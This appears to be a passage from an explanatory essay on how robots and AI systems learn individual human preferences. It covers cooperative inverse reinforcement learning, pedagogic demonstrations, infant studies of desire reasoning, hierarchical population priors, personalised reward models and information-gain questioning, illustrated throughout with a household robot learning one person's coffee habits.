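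One version of the person was an expert who simply collected as much reward as possible. In the example that the paper illustrates, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The other version gave instructive demonstrations, choosing the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she collects along the path. In the second, φ(τ) gives the path's feature totals and φ_θ gives the totals the robot would expect from someone with her weights, so the term penalises a misleading path. η sets how much she cares about teaching the robot. In the illustrated example, she visits both areas of high reward.

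They ran each version on 500 random sets of weights and measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights.

| | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost after expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Reward lost after instructive demonstration | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Error in the weights after expert demonstration | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Error in the weights after instructive demonstration | 1.0 | 13.3 |

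With 3 features, the instructive demonstrations solved the problem almost completely. With 10, they cut the lost reward by nearly three quarters but barely improved the robot's estimates of the weights. The robot had learned to do well on that map, but the same estimates could still lead it to do badly on another, just as matching Ana's ordinary mornings doesn't prepare a robot for an empty tin. The simulated teacher also knew exactly how the robot learned, which Ana doesn't.

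### A robot that expects to be taught

In the grid experiment, the robot still interpreted every demonstration as ordinary behaviour. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) changed the robot as well as the person. Their *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and their *pragmatic* robot interprets her actions on that assumption. She follows the Boltzmann choice rule, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the robot's beliefs. Because her choices and the robot's interpretations depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues look for a mutually consistent pair of strategies, working backwards from the end of the task.

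In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, which needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, but the robot thinks she probably wants salad, which needs spinach. She does nothing for one turn. A robot using standard IRL assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so she must want soup.

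With four recipes and a person who chose quite reliably, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. When the person chose much more erratically, the success rates were 29% and 24%, so a pragmatic robot gains little from a person whose actions are mostly noise.

The people in these tests were simulations that behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected. A real person and a robot might not agree on what an action means. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red and a blue button. Pressing red to ask for the red object would be natural, but the reverse would work just as well if both the person and the robot expected it. If Ana leaves the blue mug next to the sink, she could mean "use this one" or "wash this one", and a robot that is sure she means something by it may confidently do the wrong thing.

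### Whether people teach as the theory predicts

People do change their behaviour when they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who prefers the demonstrations that would best lead an observer to the right reward function:

P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | demonstration)ᵏ

The number k measures how strongly the teacher favours the clearest examples. For instance, 2, 18 and 202 are clearer examples for teaching someone what an even number is than 2, 2 and 2.

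Ho and colleagues tested this model in two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other half, the teachers, earned one for how well a partner did after watching them. The teachers more often took a route that made their goal clear early, even though reaching it would have revealed it anyway. On the two goals for which the model predicted a difference, they took such a route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

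The second experiment used tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People doing the task took an efficient route to the goal. Teachers made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard IRL algorithm that made no allowance for teaching learned the values of the tiles better from the teachers' paths. The teachers earned as many points as the others because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, but extra steps at seven in the morning take up Ana's time.

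Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that although people do teach, it is riskier for a robot to assume that they are teaching than to assume that they aren't. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may walk on the grass. It sees someone use the pavement. A *literal* robot, which assumes she is just going somewhere, learns little, because she might have used the pavement even if grass were allowed. A *pragmatic* robot, which assumes she is teaching, reasons that if grass were allowed she would have walked on it to show this, and concludes with some confidence that it is forbidden. If she was just going somewhere, that confidence is unfounded. In the same way, a pragmatic robot that sees Ana drink from a white mug while the blue one is dirty might decide that she doesn't care about the blue mug, since otherwise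 she would have washed it to show that she did.

They prove that the pragmatic robot's mistake is never the less costly one. Write U(person, robot) for how well a pair does together. Then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

Each step follows from a definition. A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. A pedagogic person is defined as one who does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't improve the result either. A robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour therefore does at least as well, on any task, as one that makes the opposite mistake.

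According to the proof, the pragmatic robot should still do better than the literal one when people really are teaching. Milli and Dragan checked this on the coloured-tile data and found that the pragmatic robot did slightly worse even with the participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. It did clearly worse with the participants who were just doing the task.

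Part of the reason is that not everyone asked to teach did so in the expected way. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in the simulation, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

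Using a mixture of the two models didn't help the robot infer the values of the tiles more accurately either, even though the mixture predicted the teachers' actions much better. Milli and Dragan show that this can happen when a model gets better at predicting behaviour whose cause was already obvious but worse at predicting the ambiguous behaviour that the robot has to interpret. For example, predicting more accurately that Ana will choose coffee over water would not help a robot work out why she chose tea.

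The results favour a robot that lets Ana teach but doesn't read too much into what she does. It can still benefit from her lessons, as the standard algorithm did in the experiment by Ho and colleagues.

### Tests with real users in 2025 and 2026

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested the CIRL idea with real people in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. In *AssistanceZero*, they call a CIRL game by its newer name, *assistance game*. Their assistant helps a person build a house but cannot see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

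With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because nearly everything it tried at first was wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions. The assistant used these predictions to look ahead, much as a chess program does.

Each participant built the same house several times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. On average, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. It also learned from corrections, so when a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others with the same mistake.

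Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated user on recordings of people rather than on a theory of how people teach. They recorded five people building houses, half of the time with a human helper, and combined imitation of these recordings with planning. A simulated user that only pursued the reward was much better than real people, completing 99% of a house in ten minutes when they completed 80%. Learning from recordings avoids some of the trouble that Milli and Dragan found, because any teaching that people do is already in the data. The study shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions, but the experimenters gave each participant a plan to build, so it doesn't show whether the assistant could learn what that person values.

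Letting people explain a demonstration as they give it also helps. In a user study for *CIVIL* (2025), ten people taught a robot by demonstrating a task, placing markers and saying what mattered. The robot learned more from a few such demonstrations than a robot that only copied actions did in the same training time. But eight of the ten had used robots before, so they may have known better than Ana would what a robot needs to see.

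Most people have to guess what the robot has learned. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies in which people taught robots. In three of them, the robot only appeared to learn, through scripted movements and glances. People still exaggerated their actions, adjusted their timing and changed their demonstrations to suit it. Ana may well be willing to teach, but CIRL assumes that she can tell what the robot currently believes, and a well-timed nod could mislead her. The robot could give her something to correct by acting on its current guess while she watched, or by asking her a question.

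### Whether a lesson is about Ana or about coffee

In CIRL, a deliberate demonstration is especially good evidence of what the teacher wants. Research on infants suggests such a demonstration may sometimes be evidence of something else. In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy* (Egyed, Király and Gergely, 2013), 18-month-olds watched an adult react to one unfamiliar object with pleasure and to another with displeasure. She first addressed some of the infants with signals such as eye contact, and reacted without addressing the others. She then left, and either she or a stranger came in and held out a hand for one of the objects without looking at either.

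There were 80 infants in four groups of 20, including a control group that saw no emotional reactions.

| How the adult reacted | Who asked for an object | Odds of choosing the object she liked, relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the infant | A stranger | 3.9 times as high |
| Not addressing the infant | A stranger | No reliable difference |
| Not addressing the infant | The same adult | 5.1 times as high |

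Infants who had only watched the adult treated her reaction as a personal preference. They gave her the object she liked, as the older toddlers did in the broccoli experiment, but didn't assume a stranger would like it too. Infants she had addressed gave the stranger that object, as if she had told them which one was good.

The groups were small, and the result for the infants she addressed only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). No group had the adult address the infants and then return herself, so the experiment doesn't show whether those infants also took the reaction as her personal taste. The theory behind the experiment, that infants are specially prepared to learn from people who address them, is disputed. Infants also follow an adult's gaze after other attention-grabbing movements, such as a shiver.

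The comparison with robots is only an analogy, because Ana is an adult with her own ideas about what a robot needs to know. But it suggests a mistake a robot could make. If she turns to the robot to show it how to make coffee, she may measure the beans carefully, use a clean white mug and leave out her own habits, because she is teaching it how coffee is made. A robot that took all this as her preference would conclude that she likes white mugs. A robot should therefore record whether she was addressing it, and check what it learned from the lesson against what she does on mornings when she isn't teaching.

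## Starting from what most people like

Thirty mornings and a few lessons give the robot little evidence about Ana, however carefully it interprets them. Evidence about other people is much easier to get, because its manufacturer could study thousands of kitchens before the robot enters Ana's. Russell favours having the robot learn from those kitchens what people usually like and how much they vary. It can then use Ana's few reactions to work out where she falls among them.

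Much of the recent research on this idea concerns chatbots, which also have little data about each person. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that a person has to read and compare answers for every preference they give, so a system has to model a new user from a handful of examples. The same mathematics applies to a robot learning what a cup of coffee is worth to someone.

### A population with room for individuals

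A *hierarchical model* describes people on two levels. The upper level is a population with an average taste and a spread around it. The lower level is the individual, whose taste is one draw from that population and whose behaviour reflects it imperfectly. For a single feature, such as milk in coffee, the simplest version is

wᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)
yᵢₜ = wᵢ + noise, where the noise ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here wᵢ is the weight that person i puts on milk, μ is the average weight, and τ² is the variance across people. Each observed reaction y equals the person's weight plus noise with variance σ², because someone who likes milk may still grimace when the coffee is too hot. The distribution of w is the robot's *population prior*, which is what it assumes about a new person based on data about others.

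Suppose, with invented numbers, that most people like milk in their coffee, so that μ = +2 and τ² = 1. Ana doesn't, and her reactions to milk average −1. The noise variance is 4. After n reactions with an average of ȳ, the robot's best estimate of her weight is

ŵ = (μ/τ² + nȳ/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²) = (8 − n) / (4 + n)

This is a weighted average of μ and ȳ. With these variances, the population prior has as much weight as four of Ana's reactions.

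| Reactions observed | Share of the estimate that comes from Ana | Estimated weight on milk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +2.00 |
| 1 | 20% | +1.40 |
| 3 | 43% | +0.71 |
| 8 | 67% | 0 |
| 12 | 75% | −0.25 |
| 100 | 96% | −0.88 |

If the robot adds milk whenever its estimate is above zero, and Ana reacts once each morning, it serves her coffee with milk, as the average person likes it, for about a week. After twelve mornings it has stopped adding milk, but it still estimates a 31% chance that she likes it.

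The robot changes its estimate slowly, which is reasonable given its assumptions. In this population, only about one person in 44 dislikes milk, and about one in 740 dislikes it as much as Ana does, so a few bad reactions are more likely to be noise. If tastes varied more (τ² = 4), the same reactions would bring the estimate down to zero after two mornings. If everyone had the same taste (τ² = 0), the estimate would stay at +2 forever. The robot therefore needs to know how much people differ as well as what they like on average.

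It has to learn both from data. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) extended IRL to a group of demonstrators in this way.

1. Draw a possible population at random.
2. For each demonstrator, draw a reward function from that population, along with a number for how reliably the person acts on it.
3. Calculate how probable each person's demonstration would be if these draws were correct.
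4. Repeat many times, and give each set of draws a weight according to how well it explains all the demonstrations together.

So each person's behaviour affects what the program expects of everyone else. Step 3 uses the Boltzmann choice rule, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call awkward and hard to justify. They also give a version without the rule, which only makes an assumption about how far people fall short of the best possible behaviour. Either version can treat one person doing several tasks like several people doing one task. For example, Ana on a workday and Ana on a Sunday could be two draws from the same population.

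### How infants learn that tastes differ

Infants, too, may have to learn how much people's tastes differ. In the broccoli experiment, Repacholi and Gopnik found that when the adult had acted delighted by the crackers, 72% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 76% of the 18-month-olds' were crackers. When she had acted delighted by the broccoli, 12.5% of the younger infants' offers were broccoli, compared with 69% of the older infants'.

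The first of those percentages is one infant out of eight, because 68% of the 14-month-olds gave the adult nothing. When the adult liked broccoli, the younger half of the 18-month-olds chose wrongly 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and the older half only 8% of the time.

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain the shift as a rational choice between two hypotheses. The simpler hypothesis is that everyone shares one set of preferences, and the more flexible one is that each person has their own. The flexible hypothesis fits almost any pattern of choices, so it gives no single pattern a high probability in advance. An infant whose family nearly all prefer crackers does better with the simple hypothesis at first, and can attribute an occasional choice of broccoli to chance. As examples accumulate, chance becomes a poor explanation of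 why the same person keeps choosing broccoli, and the flexible hypothesis becomes more probable.

Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who sees its own food choices and those of a parent and a sibling, with ten times as many observations of its own. After a few observations, the simulated child expected the adult to want crackers, and after many it expected her to want broccoli. But when the child started out thinking it equally likely that everyone has the same tastes or that tastes differ, the simulation also predicted that offers of crackers would rise before they fell. The original results don't show this rise. The simulation fits them better if the child starts out 90% sure that everyone has the same tastes.

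Age alone can't show that seeing people disagree causes the change, because infants learn many other things between 14 and 18 months. *Learning to reason about desires* describes a more direct test, in which infants under 18 months watched two adults who liked either the same objects or different ones. Infants who had seen the adults disagree later gave an adult the food she enjoyed, even when they disliked it themselves, while those who had seen them agree offered their own favourite.

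The strength of the evidence about the individual also matters. Lucas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ma and Xu in which 16-month-olds saw an adult pick a boring toy six times. When she had passed over a larger number of exciting toys, 44% of the infants later offered her a boring toy, compared with 9% when there had been only boring toys to pick from.

Older children make finer distinctions. Kushnir and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that took five red discs out of a box in which all, half or 18% of the toys were red discs. Each child then chose which of three toys the puppet liked, and repeated the task with other toys. On average, the children picked the puppet's toy 0.96, 1.29 and 1.67 times out of 2, where guessing would give 0.67. A puppet picking at random would always take five red discs from the first box, but would do so only one time in 32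 from the second and about one time in 5,300 from the third. By the same reasoning, if Ana takes the blue mug five mornings in a row from a cupboard with nine equally clean white ones, she is very unlikely to be picking at random.

Both of Lucas and colleagues' hypotheses correspond to values of the variance in the milk formula. A variance of zero means everyone has the same taste, while a large variance comes close to treating each person as a separate case. A robot that learns the variance can settle anywhere in between, bringing crackers to a stranger and broccoli to someone who has shown they like it. But it has to have seen people disagree. A robot trained only in homes where everyone took milk would estimate a variance near zero and keep treating Ana's grimaces as noise.

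### How much people differ at home

The amount of variation depends on the object. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people where they keep 15 household items and how fixed each item's place is, on a scale from 1 (random) to 5 (always the same). They used the answers to tune a language model, which simulated how residents with different personalities would move things around over 14 days. They then compared two ways of predicting which room an item was in.

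| Items | Accuracy from population habits | Accuracy using the resident's personality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed places, such as toothbrush and pillow | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Middle group, including the mug | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| Variable places, such as phone and water bottle | 47.8% | 61.0% |

Li and colleagues combine the two predictions with a weight that depends on the item. The robot uses only population habits when the score is above 4.3, only the personal prediction when it is below 3.8, and a proportional mix of the two in between. The weight does for each item what τ² does in the milk formula.

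Real people, however, usually preferred predictions based on population habits. In a blind comparison, they chose the personal prediction in 28.4% of decided cases for the fixed items and 36.3% for the variable ones, such as a phone. The higher figure for variable items supports personalising where habits vary. One possible reason for the low figures overall is that the simulated residents' behaviour came from a program that had their personality scores, whereas real people's personalities may be a poor guide to where they leave their phones. A robot would get better evidence from watching where Ana puts her phone than from a personality test.

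People also judge by different criteria. In a study of app designs, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), some participants judged by colour and others by layout or font. Even people who attended to the same feature could disagree about it, as when some valued images as an aid and others rejected them as a distraction. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) reduces differences in how people arrange objects at home to the weights they give four considerations: space, habit, which things belong together, and common sense. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds that households often have quirks that defy common sense, and that a robot should sometimes leave an object alone instead of putting it in the wrong place.

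Some research on personal preferences removes the differences between people from its data. In Housekeep, a collection of tidying tasks, different people often accept different places for the same object. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) combines their answers into a single "user" whose preferred place for each object is the one that people accepted most often. A robot could score perfectly on that test by learning what most people prefer, without learning anything about any one person.

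A single reward function for everyone has a similar effect. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that can't tell the two groups apart can either always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes how opposed preferences cancel out in training. If one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, the shared reward function rates both styles about equally and serves neither user.

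### Learning what people share and where each person differs

The methods that avoid this problem learn most of what they need from everyone's data and describe the individual with a small set of numbers. The robot only has to learn those few numbers about Ana, so it needs little evidence.

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied the method that online shops use to recommend products. They asked 1,284 people whether they would put pairs of groceries on the same shelf. Each person answered for about 30 of the 179 pairs. Overall 48% of the answers were "no", 29% "maybe" and 23% "yes", and for many pairs opinion split into distinct camps. The program predicts a person's answer as

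answer = m + b(pair) + b(person) + s(pair)·t(person)

where m is the average answer, b(pair) is how readily people in general put those two items together, and b(person) is how readily this person puts any two items together. The last term captures individual taste. It multiplies a short list of hidden characteristics of the pair by a matching list for the person, and the program finds both lists by fitting the known answers. One characteristic might separate people who group things by shape from people who group them by use.

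A robot could get the answers from Ana's shelves without asking her. Abdo and colleagues gave their program a camera, which it used to detect which products stood together. When they moved the coffee from the shelf with the tea to the shelf with the flour, the program changed its predictions for other items and put the sugar and the cake mix on separate shelves. It could draw a conclusion about sugar from the position of the coffee because it had data on how more than 1,200 other people sort groceries.

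Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, extended the idea from shelves to exact positions, such as where things go on a desk. One neural network compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, and another uses that list to arrange a scene. They trained the networks on arrangements by 67 people. Eight other people rated the tidiness of the results by their own standards, from 0 to 10.

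Placing each object at its average position across people scored 2.70, while the personalised arrangements scored 8.76. Most of that difference has little to do with personal taste, because averaging can put an object where nobody wants it. If half of people put the lamp on the left and half on the right, the average position is in the middle. In the two realistic scenes, a dining table and an office desk, a method that learned the most likely relative positions, without personalising, scored 7.40, about a point and a half below the personalised arrangements' average of about 9.0. Copying the arrangement the person had made themselves did almost as well as personalising, scoring 8.51 over all the scenes. The learned list of preferences is more useful when there is no arrangement to copy, for instance when Ana buys a new lamp.

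The same approach works with choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes *variational preference learning*, in which one network takes a few of a person's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden description z of that person. Another network predicts the reward R(s, z) of a situation s for someone with description z. Training balances how well the predicted rewards explain the choices against how far the distribution over z departs from the population prior, so weak evidence keeps the description close to average, as in the milk example.

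Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and users. In one task, the robot tidied a kitchen for users who sorted things either by function or by material, and it had to infer each user's rule from where similar objects already were. The method outperformed a single shared reward function, which averaged the users' preferences or, where there was a majority, fitted only the majority's. In a test with chatbot answers and two types of user, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, against 50% for the shared function. But the shared function could hardly have scored above 50%, because the researchers had removed the cases on which both types agreed.

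Barreto and colleagues keep IRL's weighted sum of features but give each person their own weights. Their program learns the features from many people's choices instead of taking them from a designer, so nobody has to be able to explain their reasons. For a new person, it keeps these features and fits only the weights, which is a simple calculation with a single best answer. When the program learned its features without data on who made each choice, adding personal weights afterwards hardly helped, possibly because the features that explain average opinion are not the ones on which people differ.

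They also proved that if a program learns from a fixed number of people, some error can remain however many choices each person makes. The bound on the error shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is therefore lowest when each answer comes from a different person. In practice, though, each person has to answer more than one question, or the program couldn't tell people's tastes apart.

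A further option is to learn a good starting point. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use *meta-learning*, which trains a program to learn quickly from a few examples. Everyone's reward function is a weighted combination of the same base functions, and the program finds the starting weights w₀ by repeating two steps:

1. For each person in a small group, start from w₀ and adjust the weights slightly to fit a few of that person's choices.
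2. Test the adjusted weights on the person's other choices, and change w₀ and the base functions so that the next adjustment will work better.

The best starting point is the one from which a small correction in the right direction works well for as many people as possible, and it need not be the average person's weights.

### How many examples a new person has to give

In published results, the number of choices a system needs from each person ranges from three to thirty. *P-GenRM* (2026), which predicts which chatbot answer a person will prefer, was right 59.8% of the time with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Barreto and colleagues' method reached about 70% accuracy with ten choices and worked well with thirty, but improved little after that.

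For the groceries, Abdo and colleagues measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of a program's predictions that are right with the share of the true answers it finds. A perfect score is 1. Predicting the average opinion for everyone scored 0.45. Their program scored 0.60 after eight well-chosen questions or about twelve random ones, and 0.63 after twenty. It needed data from about 750 earlier users to reach its full accuracy for new ones. Poddar and colleagues likewise found in simulation that well-chosen questions halved the number of questions needed.

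The tests with simulated users may be too easy. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three data sets. One has only two types of user and another has four, and each type cares about a single quality, such as honesty. If there are only two types, one clear answer to the right question is enough to tell which type Ana is. The third data set creates its users by mixing ten existing reward models. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users were more varied, with 13 features that each user either liked or disliked, but they had no mild preferences and never chose inconsistently.

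With real people, the gains from personalising can be very small. Cai and colleagues used choices by 1,287 people who had each held about six conversations with chatbots. One shared reward function predicted 64.4% of the choices. Most of the personalised methods they compared did no better, and some did worse. Their own method reached 64.9%, or 65.3% with a newer underlying model. On a second data set, with 50 choices from each new person, it gained one to two points. These people may have agreed about most answers, or given too few examples for any method to detect their differences.

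### People far from the average

A population prior most helps people who resemble the population. In the milk example, after three reactions, the prior reduces the average squared error of the robot's estimates across everyone from 1.33 to 0.57. For a person whose true weight is −1, it raises the error from 1.33 to 3.18. The prior improves the estimates for about 93% of people and worsens them for the 7% who are furthest from the average. Ana is among the 7%, but the robot can't detect this from her first few mornings.

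Cai and colleagues looked for this pattern in their data. For the worst-served tenth of users in the conversation data, their method predicted about 38% of choices correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin, and other methods did worse still. But luck can produce much of this result. If a method were 65% accurate for everyone and each person's score depended on only ten test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. Only half of each person's six or so conversations were available for testing, so luck must account for some of the low scores. In the second data set, where 40 people had each made thousands of choices, accuracy also dropped sharply for the worst-served users, though Cai and colleagues report below-chance accuracy only for the conversations. Some people do seem harder to predict, but the method's true accuracy for them is probably higher than 38%.

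One remedy is to give people with unusual tastes more weight in training. Cai and colleagues gave extra weight to the users their program predicted worst. This raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of users by less than one percentage point, and focusing on the hardest tenth in each training group worked less well than focusing on the hardest half. A program can't easily distinguish someone with unusual tastes from someone who chooses inconsistently, and giving inconsistent choices more weight doesn't make them predictable.

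It may help more to change the assumed distribution of tastes. A bell curve makes people like Ana extremely rare, but tastes often come in groups. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes methods that sort demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward function. Some need to know the number of clusters in advance, while others infer it from the data using a prior called a *Dirichlet process*. Suppose nine people in ten put a weight of +2 on milk and one in ten puts a weight of −1. After three reactions averaging −1, the odds are 3.2 to 1 that Ana belongs to the smaller group, and the robot's estimate of her weight is −0.29. It stops adding milk after three mornings instead of eight. Part of the improvement comes from assuming that many more people are like her, which the manufacturer would have to establish from data. The robot would still do badly for a person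 who fitted neither group.

Barreto and colleagues' result about whom to ask suggests another remedy, collecting data from more people instead of more data from the same people. A larger sample is more likely to include people who drink their coffee black and to give the robot a realistic idea of how common they are. It may still include no one who shares Ana's particular combination of tastes.

The robot can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess while it is still unsure. If it leaves the milk in a jug beside the cup, someone who likes milk loses a few seconds, and Ana avoids a week of coffee she doesn't want. Whether she picks up the jug is also clearer evidence of her taste than her facial expression.

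## Asking the person and remembering the answers

In the milk example, the robot gave Ana coffee she disliked for about a week, because its population prior outweighed her first few grimaces. It could have asked on the first morning whether she takes milk. Suppose a clear answer has a noise variance of 0.1, compared with 4 for a facial expression. One answer then counts for as much as forty mornings of reactions and moves the robot's estimate of her weight on milk from +2 to −0.73.

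Ana can also tell the robot what to do in situations that haven't come up yet, such as what to make when the coffee runs out. Some researchers therefore want the robot to ask her questions and record her answers. But every question takes some of her attention, so the robot has to choose its questions carefully.

### Choosing a question

People can't always demonstrate what they want. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that an aggressive driving manoeuvre or a smooth movement of a robot arm with many joints is hard to perform, and also hard to rate with a number. Sadigh and colleagues instead asked people which of two trajectories they preferred, such as two ways for a car to drive. As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, each answer reduced the weight of the candidate reward functions that fitted it poorly. The program generated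 each pair so that the answer would remove as much of this weight, or "volume", as possible. In a driving simulation, it approached the right reward function faster than programs that didn't choose or generate their own questions.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) identifies a flaw in this rule. The expected volume depends only on how evenly the robot's predictions are divided between the possible answers, and two identical options divide them most evenly. The person then has to pick at random, and the robot learns nothing. The rule works in practice only because the program's search for the best question usually stops before it finds a pair of identical options. Even when the options differ, they are often almost equally good, which makes the question hard to answer.

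A better rule is to choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*:

gain(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer to q)]

Here θ is what the person wants, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when the robot is certain. The gain also equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew θ. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

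Suppose the robot again considers taste and caffeine equally likely, with the drink values from the earlier example and α = 1. The table compares five questions under the two rules.

| Question to Ana | Expected volume removed (at most 0.5) | Expected information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or water? | 0.21 | 0 |
| Coffee or tea? | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Decaf or tea? | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| This cup of decaf or an identical one? | 0.50 | 0 |
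| Is it mainly for the caffeine? (if she answers correctly 95% of the time) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Volume removal gives the useless question about identical cups the same score as the direct question about caffeine. Information gain scores the direct question higher than the useless one, and about 27 times as high as one more choice between coffee and tea.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules in simulations and with real users. Information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Letting people answer "About Equal" helped volume removal a great deal, but learning was still faster with information gain. *APReL* (2021), a software library, also offers a rule based on regret, which aims to find the best behaviour without necessarily learning the whole reward function. According to *Learning Preferences for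 Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a robot should take account of any demonstrations before it starts choosing comparisons. Ana's robot should therefore watch her first, then ask about whatever it could not learn from the month of mornings.

### Preferences written as sentences

The early methods described a preference as a set of weights on features. Language models made it possible to write the preference as a sentence instead, and to use what the model had already learned about objects. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a person typed where a few things go, for example that yellow shirts and white socks belong in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarised these examples as a rule, that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and used the rule to place other clothes.

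Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios with two example objects for each storage place. It put 91.2% of new objects in the right place. When the model saw the examples but didn't write a rule first, it scored 78.5%. With no examples, it scored 45.6% by relying on common sense about where people put things, which was a poor substitute for knowing this person's habits. A real robot using the method put away 85.0% of the objects in its tests. The rule was right for every object the robot located, and the failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects.

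The examples also fit another rule, that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else in the drawer. The two rules put black socks in different places, and TidyBot picks one rule without asking.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that watches a person put groceries in a fridge twice and then asks them questions.

1. A language model writes five candidate preferences that fit both demonstrations. Each starts with a probability of one fifth.
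2. For each pair of candidates, the model writes two yes-or-no questions, which makes 20 in all.
3. The model plays a user with each candidate preference in turn, to estimate how likely that user would be to answer "yes".
4. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates the probabilities.
5. It stops when one plan for the groceries is nearly as good as any other plan, averaged over the candidates that are still plausible.

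The last step lets the system stop before it has identified the right candidate. A robot with this rule would ask about Ana's motive when the tin was empty but not when it was full.

In 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT found the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that asked no questions was right 35% of the time. Another, which ran the whole conversation by itself, was right 39% of the time, and APRICOT asked 72% fewer questions than it did. APRICOT assumes that one of its five candidate preferences is correct. If none of them mentions the blue mug, it can't learn from the person's answers that the mug matters. A later section discusses this problem.

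These results come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old. More recent research has extended the method to other kinds of knowledge and longer periods. For example, Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Hashimoto and colleagues that uses expected information gain to choose questions about who owns an object. Hu and colleagues studied when a robot should ask.

### Questions at the breakfast table

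In Hu and colleagues' EgoAsk, the person wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the person handles an object, a language model lists the jobs the robot might later do with it and the personal facts that could affect each job. For each fact, the model generates two possible answers and predicts how each would change what the robot does. The system drops questions whose answers it has already stored and postpones those the person has recently skipped. It scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 for how closely it relates to what the person is doing, and again for how much the answer would help. It multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest product, or none if every product is zero. If Ana is drinking from the blue mug, the system might ask what she usually drinks from it.

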